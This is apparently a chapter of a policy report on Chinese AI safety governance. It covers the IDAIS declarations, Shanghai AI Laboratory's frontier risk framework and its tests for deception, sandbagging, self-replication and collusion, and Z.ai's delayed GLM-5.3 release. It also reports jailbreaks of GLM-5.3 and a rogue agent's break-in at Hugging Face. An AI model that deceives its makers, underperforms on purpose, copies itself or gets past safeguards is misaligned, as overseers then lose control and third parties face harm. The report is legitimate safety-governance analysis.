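Later documents kept the Politburo's wording. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for the same three systems, as does the principle on loss of control in version 3.0 of TC260's framework. Outsiders can seldom trace a path from an expert briefing to a Chinese policy document more clearly than this, but nobody outside the briefing knows whether Zheng suggested the three systems or officials had already decided on them.

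Xue's influence on an earlier text is easier to establish, because the advisers wrote it themselves. In 2021 a committee that Xue chaired for the Ministry of Science and Technology published a set of ethical norms with the ministry's authority, including a requirement that AI always remain under human control. The same requirement now appears in the 2026 chair's statement and in TC260's framework.

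Singer and colleagues think the Politburo session suggests that people in CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders. That is plausible, but Zheng's university isn't one of CnAISDA's eight founders. The leaders evidently also consult scientists outside the association, who may have reached similar conclusions independently.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese scholars have made their strongest public statements jointly with foreign scholars, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series near Oxford in October 2023. Zhang is a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Further dialogues followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in April 2026.

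The Beijing meeting proposed red lines for AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps build weapons of mass destruction. Zhang Peng of Z.ai was among those who signed, 19 months before he signed the superintelligence statement.

The Shanghai statement focuses on deception. It says that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' control, whereas earlier statements mostly described future dangers. It calls for evidence of safety from developers, red lines that other countries can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and Fu signed it, along with researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhu Yibo also signed; he is a co-founder of StepFun, which was not among the first signatories of the domestic industry pledge. Wei Kai and Hu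 Naying of CAICT signed as well, so the warning had at least some support inside a ministry's research institute.

The London statement is more urgent and much more specific. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in full in both languages. The participants, who included all four founders of the series, predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They expected some damage whatever governments did, and thought biological misuse would follow more slowly. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that several of the university's experts signed.

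The signatories want governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model that reaches a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. They want these rules set out in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and they consider delays particularly important for open weights because nobody can recall them after release. On biology, they recommend that developers of open models remove the most dangerous knowledge from the training data, though they admit that this would only slow the spread of dangerous biological abilities.

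The London statement covers what the Chinese industry pledge leaves out, including a stop condition. Yao and Zhang helped to draft the statement, and a Tsinghua institute published it in Chinese on its website.

### Speaking for China, or for oneself

The same scholars appear abroad in different capacities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which scientists from many countries drew up, has Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory on its steering committee, all in a personal capacity. In the same month, Yao and Xue spoke at the workshop of an association that claims to represent China. This ambiguity lets scholars say things that a diplomat can't and lets foreigners talk to people the government listens to, without binding the government.

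Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue and Zeng to discuss existential risk with two Western scientists at an event on Capitol Hill on April 30, 2026. Asked whether the world had come together against the threat, Xue said its efforts were fragmented and not very effective, partly because of geopolitics. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) reproduces Xue's answers.

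Xue was more protective of Chinese regulation. He said it "still has weaknesses and problems", without naming any, but had supported AI development "in a balanced way". He described an "agile" approach in which officials act quickly, work with companies and avoid heavy punishment when milder measures would work. He also told Sanders that leading Chinese companies had signed updated safety commitments in 2025. The published 2025 text names no companies, a discrepancy that a foreign audience would have had trouble spotting.

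Other Chinese scientific bodies keep closer to the Foreign Ministry's language. *New initiative advocates for global AI governance* (Jiang, 2026), a China Daily article, reports that 16 associations of scientists and engineers issued a global governance initiative in April 2026. The initiative calls for a "people-centered" approach and a fair and inclusive framework.

### What the government asks for

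Official diplomacy focuses on development at least as much as safety. On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, mainly to promote cooperation in innovation and close the gap between rich and poor countries. At the World AI Conference the day after the founding, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said that AI must stay "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

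The new organisation is outside the UN system, which is in some tension with China's long-standing position that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. The UN Secretary-General's attendance at the signing helped ease that tension.

Many governments want training places and infrastructure. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that during consultations for the UN's dialogue on AI governance in 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's offer therefore suits the governments it hopes to win over better than a programme of red lines would.

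Chinese officials talk about severe risks from AI. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, compared AI to Pandora's box in March 2025. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, includes a warning from Xi Jinping about loss of control. But the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that policymakers in China largely regard AI as powerful and governable.

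The Foreign Ministry expressed that position in September 2026, when it called the slowdown proposed by Anthropic's chief executive "fearmongering". Its response suggests that officials would be suspicious of a delay requested by an American company. Chinese developers are behind the leading American ones, and a freeze could keep them there. The response doesn't directly contradict the London statement, since delaying one dangerous model is a much smaller step than slowing the whole field.

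Later that month Xi spent three days at the White House, and the two governments began a dialogue on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The scholars had wanted official talks for years. Xue had told Sanders in April that the two countries could work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. The Foreign Ministry has few technical staff, so it may well need people like Yao and Xue to prepare such talks. But export controls complicate their position. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA founder, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations named. The list doesn't forbid conversation, but it makes American researchers nervous about technical work with anyone on it.

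### Does closeness to the state help or silence them?

These scholars may matter because they are insiders. Xue advises the cabinet and has chaired a ministry's committee, Zhou leads the TC260 working group on AI safety, and Xi once wrote Yao a public letter of praise. When Hinton visited Shanghai in 2025, Yao joined him at a meeting with the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo. An outside campaigner would be unlikely to get such a meeting.

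The scholars' concerns also seem to reach official texts. The London statement listed protecting critical infrastructure first among its measures against cyberattack. Three months later, the chair's statement of the World AI Conference warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure. The influence may be smaller than the timing suggests, because by then any official who followed the news had reason to worry about AI and hacking. The Minister of State Security, whose call for a risk-control system China Daily reported in September, would hardly have needed scholars to point out the risk.

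The opposite reading is that insiders have to be careful. University presidents in China are generally party officials, and Singer and colleagues observe that this keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Xue's answers in Washington fit this reading, since he was frank about the world's failures but vague about China's. The London statement names no company or agency, and mentions China only alongside the United States, as a country with a special responsibility.

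This evidence is weaker than it looks, because joint statements seldom name culprits and the Western signatories didn't criticise their own governments by name either. Closeness to the state also doesn't prevent alarming language. At the World AI Conference in 2024, Yao told a Chinese audience that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

The limits on what Chinese scholars can say seem to depend more on whom they criticize than on the subject. A scholar can warn of human extinction on an official stage, and can call for laws that China doesn't have, as long as the call is addressed to all countries. Saying that a particular Chinese company has broken its safety promise, or that the CAC tests for the wrong things, would be riskier. This is a serious weakness for commitments that depend on outsiders noticing when a company breaks them, because the people best able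 to check have the most to lose by speaking up.

The scholars' influence also has limits. They got their institute, but Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and it has not received the testing role that the Third Plenum's language seemed to promise. The London signatories asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity to evaluate frontier models for cyberattack and biological misuse. Chinese leaders could grant that request without admitting fault or slowing companies down. The state-led safety benchmark the authorities started building in July 2026 would be an obvious place to begin, if it expands to cover more than data leaks and hallucinations.

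## Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of CnAISDA's eight founders, already does some of the testing that the London signatories asked countries to organise. In July 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, which writes the newsletter AI Safety in China. The claim that this is China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models comes from Concordia AI itself, but the framework does set warning levels for dangerous capabilities and specify when developers should stop, which neither TC260's framework nor the industry pledge does.

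### The laboratory and its co-author

AI Frontiers describes the laboratory as "state-backed", a term that doesn't specify how much of its money comes from the Shanghai government, the central government or companies it works with. Its ties to officials are clearer. Like every member of CnAISDA, it is under state supervision. At the World AI Conference where it launched the framework, it ran a plenary session with a Shanghai district government, and a vice-minister of science and technology gave a speech. At another session, Huo Fupeng of the state planning agency praised the laboratory's "45-degree law" as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. Huo wasn't approving the framework itself, but the laboratory is very unlikely to have thought the subject politically risky.

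Concordia AI is not a state body. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, called it "a Beijing-based social enterprise" at the Seoul summit, according to its own transcript, and it also describes itself as "mission-driven" and "independent". These descriptions don't show who funds it. It does depend on access to state institutions. It collected companies' safety practices with one in 2024 and later wrote the framework with another. Concordia AI is also one of the main English-language sources on Chinese AI safety, so much of what foreigners read about the framework comes from an organization that helped write it.

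### The 45-degree law

The framework grew out of an idea that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented in 2024. Under this idea, development should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of a model's capability against its safety, so that every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. This is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit of measurement.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) makes the idea more practical by adding two lines. A red line marks an extreme risk, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching a red line. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter safeguards and better evidence that they are safe. The paper openly acknowledges Western influence, presenting yellow lines as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

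### One risk, from identification to governance

The second version of the framework appeared in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for open models, lists the six stages of the laboratory's framework: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. The successor to Lantern, the invented model that could find unknown flaws in power-station software, can illustrate how these stages work.

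The developer first identifies the kind of risk. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's web page on the project, sorts risks by source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operators' errors or a model's misjudgements, and systemic risks from a mismatch between technology and institutions. A criminal who used Lantern's successor to attack a power station would be misusing it. If the power company connected the model to its controls and the model misread a sensor, that would be an accident.

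The next step is to set thresholds. A red line is an outcome that society can't accept, and a yellow line describes a threat that could lead to it. For the successor, the red line might be an attack that leaves a whole region without electricity, and the yellow line might be the ability to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack without an expert's help. These two lines are invented examples. The second version of the framework sets its own red and yellow lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

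In the analysis, the developer asks where people will use the model and under what controls (the deployment environment), who or what might cause harm with it (the threat source), and what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen (the enabling capability). The laboratory's companion paper, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applies this to cyber offence. The environments it considers range from criminals' anonymous servers to a state's isolated facilities. The threat sources range from people who want to launch more attacks at lower cost to state-sponsored groups. The capabilities include security knowledge and general skill in coding and reasoning. Lantern's successor would be far less worrying if only the makers of power-station software could use it than if anyone could open an account.

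The paper also distinguishes between two risks: a model could help a human attacker ("uplift") or carry out an attack itself ("autonomy"). To test uplift, the authors use capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set contains 40 professional-level tasks. To test autonomy, they check whether a model can get from analysing a weakness to a working attack on its own.

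The results put the model in a zone, and each zone requires a different response.

| Zone | When the developer controls access | When the developer wants to release open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if altered versions would also be acceptably safe |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards, authorisation and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release, or access through an API while the developer evaluates releasing the weights |
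| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspend or postpone release |

Lantern's successor can write a working attack unaided, so it is at least in the yellow zone. The company could check its customers' identities, restrict what they can ask for and receive through the API, and monitor where they use the model. It would then assess the remaining risk and add safeguards until that risk was acceptable. In the last stage, governance, the company sets up a risk committee, a review board and clear lines of accountability, ideally so that the team eager to launch doesn't decide alone.

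Those yellow-zone safeguards all depend on the company controlling access. For open weights, Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability. They would judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after retraining, not by how it behaves on release. They also add a fourth factor, society's resilience, so that a model crosses the threshold when environment, threat and capability together exceed what society can absorb. A country that had repaired the software in its power stations could then accept a model that would be too dangerous for a country that hadn't.

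This is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to check. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment" with no separate test for each factor, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. A company that wanted to release a model could also overestimate how well society would cope.

### The 2025 tests

The 2025 paper covers 18 models available by July 10 of that year. Eight came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen were open models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The table summarizes the tests and shows which areas the laboratory covered again in its next edition.

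| Risk area | What the 2025 tests looked at | Result | Covered in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Security challenges and autonomous attacks | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and correcting laboratory procedures | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone | Yes |
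| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different objective during development | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned | No |

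No model reached a red zone, but the persuasion result is still awkward because the laboratory's rules require controlled deployment for models in the yellow zone. Only five of the 18 models were proprietary, so if most of the 18 were in the yellow zone, at least five of those were open models, and their developers could no longer control who used them.

The laboratory was most cautious about biological risk. It couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said that a firmer conclusion would need detailed work on the possible threats. Western companies had the same difficulty that year. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory was testing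 other developers' models, so it could only publish its doubts and couldn't add safeguards itself.

The green result for AI research reflects only a test for models that appear to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing different ones. A model could pass and still be able to do a large share of a laboratory's research, the ability behind TC260's later warning about self-improvement.

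To compare capability with risk, the laboratory calculated a score for each model. It first rescaled the results of every benchmark:

rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

On a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score, 77.8, and the smallest Llama model had the lowest, 25.2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.7, which is 44.5 points above the lowest score in a range of 52.6, so its rescaled score was about 0.85. Where benchmarks exist for the particular risk, they make up half of the final score and general benchmarks make up the other half.

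This method ranks a group of models but can't set a threshold. If a new model scored 95 on the science test, DeepSeek-R1's score would fall from 0.85 to 0.64 even though the model hadn't changed. A yellow line needs to be set at a fixed level of ability, or each new release would make older models look safer.

The paper also reports that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newly released models. Under the 45-degree law, safety should rise with capability, so the industry was moving in the wrong direction on these three risks, at least by the laboratory's own measures.

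### The February 2026 update

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), version 1.5 of the technical report, covers five of the original seven areas in more detail. It uses more complex cyberattack scenarios and tests whether newly released models can persuade other models. For uncontrolled AI research, it examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent's behavior worsens as it adds to its own memory and tools. For example, it might save a shortcut that worked once and keep using it where it does harm. Such an agent is much closer to how companies now use AI than a chatbot answering questions.

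The update also proposes and tests ways of reducing these risks, which makes it more useful to a developer than a list of zones. A company that learns its agent is in the yellow zone will want to know how to get it out.

Biology and chemistry are missing, although they had the most uncertain results in 2025. The framework's second version, published five months later, includes red lines for both, so the laboratory hadn't abandoned the subject. But the update did not settle whether most models belonged in the yellow zone. Concordia AI also runs its own monitoring platform and launched a second version of it in July 2026, so the laboratory's reports are no longer the only regular Chinese tests of frontier risks.

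The laboratory's methods are fairly close to foreign ones. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, and cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on how far the laboratory's choice of risks and methods had converged with British and American work. AI Frontiers still considers Chinese evaluations far less developed than those in the United States and Britain. AI45Lab now offers the laboratory's own testing software, which draws on more than 25 datasets, so a developer without a safety team could run many of the tests itself.

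### Compared with OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has much the same structure. It moves from identifying and analysing risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, and then to safeguards. It sets risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory's red lines cover the same subjects, except for radiological and nuclear weapons. The two documents also use many of the same terms.

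OpenAI's framework also has chapters on security, model reporting, the allocation of responsibility, and how OpenAI updates and approves the framework. One part covers critical safety incidents, from detection to external reporting. These are the concerns of a developer whose deployed models could harm customers. The framework covers OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI has to act if one reaches a dangerous tier. The Shanghai laboratory's framework "serves as a guideline for general-purpose AI model developers", according to Concordia AI, and leaves them to decide whether to follow it.

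### Who has to follow it

No commercial developer has to follow the framework, because it isn't a standard and the CAC doesn't use it to judge filings. It is also unclear whether the laboratory applies the framework to its own models. The laboratory presented a reasoning model it had trained, SafeWork-R1, at the same conference as the framework, but none of the 18 models in the 2025 paper was its own. SafeWork-R1 may have come too late to be tested. The laboratory wants other developers to accept its red lines, and it could set an example by publishing how its own models measure up to them.

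The laboratory also could not carry out the red-zone response, because it tested other developers' models. If it had found that a DeepSeek model crossed a red line, it could have published the result or told a regulator, but only DeepSeek or the state could have suspended the model.

Z.ai has come closest to adopting the framework. Three of its staff are named as contributors to the November 2026 companion for open models, which uses the laboratory's red and yellow lines. This matters more than signing an industry pledge because Z.ai helped write the guidance on when a developer should hold back a model. The companion also cites one of Z.ai's releases as an example of a gradual approach.

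But Tse and colleagues only make recommendations. They invite developers to build on the document, and Z.ai never promises to apply it to its next model. They also leave loss of control out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That is a reasonable limit for a document about openness, but a company's own framework would have to cover loss of control. The companion therefore doesn't fulfil the promise Z.ai made in Seoul. It does make the missing framework harder to excuse, since the company could now adopt these zones, name the people responsible and publish the result.

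A broader claim of adoption appears on a Tsinghua University web page that lists Zhou's publications. The entry for the 2025 technical report, credited there to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), describes the work as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions" but names no institution. The laboratory's use of British software is better documented than any foreign institute's use of its framework.

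### Its influence on TC260

The laboratory has several ways of influencing TC260. Zhou chairs the committee's working group on AI safety, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of TC260's framework lists leading research laboratories among its acknowledgments. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote approvingly on the CAC's website that TC260's work was a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

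The texts show little direct borrowing. TC260's framework has five risk levels where the laboratory's has three zones, and it doesn't use red and yellow lines to decide whether a developer may release a model. The risk categories also differ. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contrasts TC260's inherent, application and secondary risks with company frameworks built around capabilities and thresholds. The laboratory's method, like those of the companies, is built around capabilities and thresholds.

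The clearest borrowing is from TC260, which Tse and colleagues cite to support their view that developers and open-source communities should agree on prohibited uses and explain the risks to people who download models. Zhou's group may yet bring thresholds into national standards. For now, TC260 and the laboratory share many worries about AI but judge how dangerous a model is differently.

### Did state backing make publication easier?

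The laboratory published before any Chinese company, possibly because it has state support and competes less for customers. A company might fear that customers would avoid a model in the yellow zone, or that a rival would release a similar model while the company waited. The laboratory faced neither problem when it assessed other developers' models. Official praise for the 45-degree law must also have helped.

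But state backing alone can't be enough. CAICT has it too, yet usually withholds the names of the models it tests, probably because it depends on their developers. The comparison suggests that independence from customers matters more than state support, though the laboratory isn't completely independent, since other developers use its evaluation platforms.

Competition doesn't prevent publication either. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and the Western companies among them compete fiercely for customers. Some had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and having one can also reassure business customers and regulators. Chinese companies may expect less benefit from publishing, because the CAC doesn't ask for a framework before a launch.

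The nature of the document probably explains more than the laboratory's funding does. A guideline for all developers is easier to publish than a promise about one's own products, because nobody can accuse the publisher of breaking it. Z.ai, a commercial company with customers and competitors, fits this explanation well. It helped write general rules for open models some months after telling the Future of Life Institute that it had no official framework of its own.

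## The delayed release of GLM-5.3 and the policy on open weights

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced its new flagship model, GLM-5.3, but withheld the weights because the model had become very good at hacking. It published them on August 28. Three months after deciding to withhold them, Z.ai had staff helping to write guidance on open models.

### What Z.ai announced

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released openly in June. All the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. On the model card for *GLM-5.3*, under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it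 practise in controlled environments, so Z.ai must have expected the capability to improve, even if the speed was a surprise.

The table shows Z.ai's own results, with those it gives for Anthropic's Fable 5.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
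| ExploitGym | Attack tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 could find flaws as well as the best American models but was clearly worse at turning them into attacks. It still completed more than three times as many attack tasks as the model Z.ai had released two months earlier.

Z.ai planned to give GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and publish the weights about two weeks later, after finishing its assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes, teaching and authorised security tests. They also report that only verified users would get the most sensitive functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

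Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. A company could have delayed a model for the same reason without saying so. Giving the reason publicly is still useful, because customers and journalists can now ask Z.ai or a competitor for an explanation if it releases the weights of a model with similar abilities without a delay.

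### Who tested the model

Z.ai's testing partners included Tsinghua University, Nankai University and six security companies or laboratories, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai also opened a website for disclosing such flaws. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code.

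Z.ai has published good, detailed evidence that GLM-5.3 can find flaws, but almost none that its safeguards work. The model card lists 16 benchmarks, none of which measures how often the model refuses malicious requests or how easily users can get around its refusals. Tsinghua is also not a fully independent tester, because Z.ai grew out of a research group in the university's computer science department.

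None of these accounts lists a regulator, or a state testing body such as CAICT, as a participant. Two of the partners are public universities, but their involvement doesn't make the delay a government decision. Z.ai may have informed officials privately under its stated notification policy. The filing requirement probably would not have given officials an occasion to intervene, because it covers public services, not the publication of weights.

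Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door discussions, beginning in June, on restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Ministry of Commerce led them, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) took part. Z.ai therefore already knew that officials were thinking about the models it released openly. No evidence connects those talks to the two-week delay, however, and the simplest explanation is that the company decided on it alone.

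Z.ai has never published the thresholds it promised in Seoul, so outsiders can't tell which result triggered the delay, or which results would have made it longer or stopped the release.

### Safeguards that stay behind

Z.ai can repair the safeguards on its own service when somebody finds a way round them, but it can't do this for downloaded copies. The filter and the monitor are separate programs on its servers, and nobody who runs the model elsewhere has to install them. The only protection that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse. Users can wear this away by retraining the model on examples in which it complies, which takes far less computing power than building the model did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) made the same point about GLM-5.2, and when it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control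 how people modified or used the published model.

Z.ai also cannot take the weights back. The model card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made to run on less powerful machines. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum hardware at 217 GB, which rules out an ordinary laptop but not a criminal group that rents a server. According to the same article, the licence is not MIT, one of the most permissive licences for open software, but licence terms restrain companies with legal departments much more than they restrain criminals.

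This makes "trusted access" a puzzling promise for an open model. Z.ai could reserve sensitive functions for verified users on its own service, but to do the same in the published weights, it would have had to train the model to refuse unverified users in a way that survived tampering.

The security research firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through simulated attacks on computer networks, and the model refused none of the offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got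 past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated attempts but never got past those of protected Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and so has reason to make an open competitor look reckless. However, Irregular's result is consistent with theirs, and Z.ai has published no figures that contradict either.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding agrees with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores.

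### What two weeks can buy

A two-week delay is long enough to find an embarrassing mistake, such as the model no longer refusing harmful requests when they are written in another language. It also lets partners use the model to look for flaws in important software before attackers have it, and lets Z.ai warn the software's maintainers. The delay is a real sacrifice for a company whose competitors release a model every few weeks.

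The delay is very short for repairing software. The reported 2,436 flaws come to about nine per project. Maintainers have to reproduce each flaw, then write and release a fix, and volunteers maintain many of these projects. Users then have to install the fix, which may take a hospital or a factory months.

Two weeks is also short for outside testing. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 twenty-two days after that model's release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, twenty days after the weights were released. An evaluator given a model on the day of its announcement and working at that pace would still have been testing when the weights came out.

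Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. It had announced the model about five months before Fasano and colleagues wrote, and it still restricts the successor to vetted organisations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

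In Z.ai's defence, defenders with access to the restricted American models already had a head start. The American centre estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems in cybersecurity, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months. Z.ai's two-week delay therefore added to a much longer one that it had not arranged. The head start is getting shorter. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

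The head start was also uneven. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers need such tools as much as the large organisations that get into Anthropic's programme. A break-in by a rogue OpenAI agent at Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, supports this argument. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on American models blocked its requests.

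The delay would have been better tied to a condition than to a date. Z.ai could have promised to publish the weights once the worst flaws had fixes, or once outside testers had failed to break the safeguards with a fixed amount of effort. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for roughly this, a tiered approach in which the openness of a release depends on demonstrated safety and context. But with open weights, a condition about safeguards might never be met, because no developer has a proven way to make refusals survive retraining. Z.ai would then have had to keep the model closed, which is presumably one reason it chose a date.

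### Xi's speech on openness and control

Four weeks before Z.ai's announcement, Xi Jinping told the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open ...", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In the same speech, he warned that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

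The timing reinforced the first half of the message. The day before, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day, it replaced Anthropic's best model at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard. Some observers concluded that China was now committed to open weights whatever the risk.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that some readings of Xi's speech overlook what came after the part on openness. Openness was the first of four "views", and the second called for "security and controllability". Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 development plan, when nobody was publishing large language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

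Existing rules do little to help officials strike that balance. TC260's warnings about open models are only advisory, and the industry pledge commits signatories only to "appropriate" measures. Z.ai, which signed the pledge, can reasonably say that two weeks of testing was appropriate, and nobody could show otherwise.

### The draft export controls

On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a more precise policy, which would add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the public could comment until November 15, and that in the meantime companies would have to register before exporting any of the technologies.

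Two entries in the draft cover things GLM-5.3 is good at. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities with AI. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that non-state actors could use the banned technology against critical infrastructure, and that the aim was to keep AI under human control. Other entries have more to do with protecting secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists models trained on sensitive national data, agents that serve defence or core government work, and designs for advanced AI chips.

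A company's obligations would depend on how its model reaches foreign users. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the main division, and the ministry's spokesperson gave the details for restricted technology.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| As a light version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
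| Installed abroad, for example on a customer's servers | Needs an export licence |
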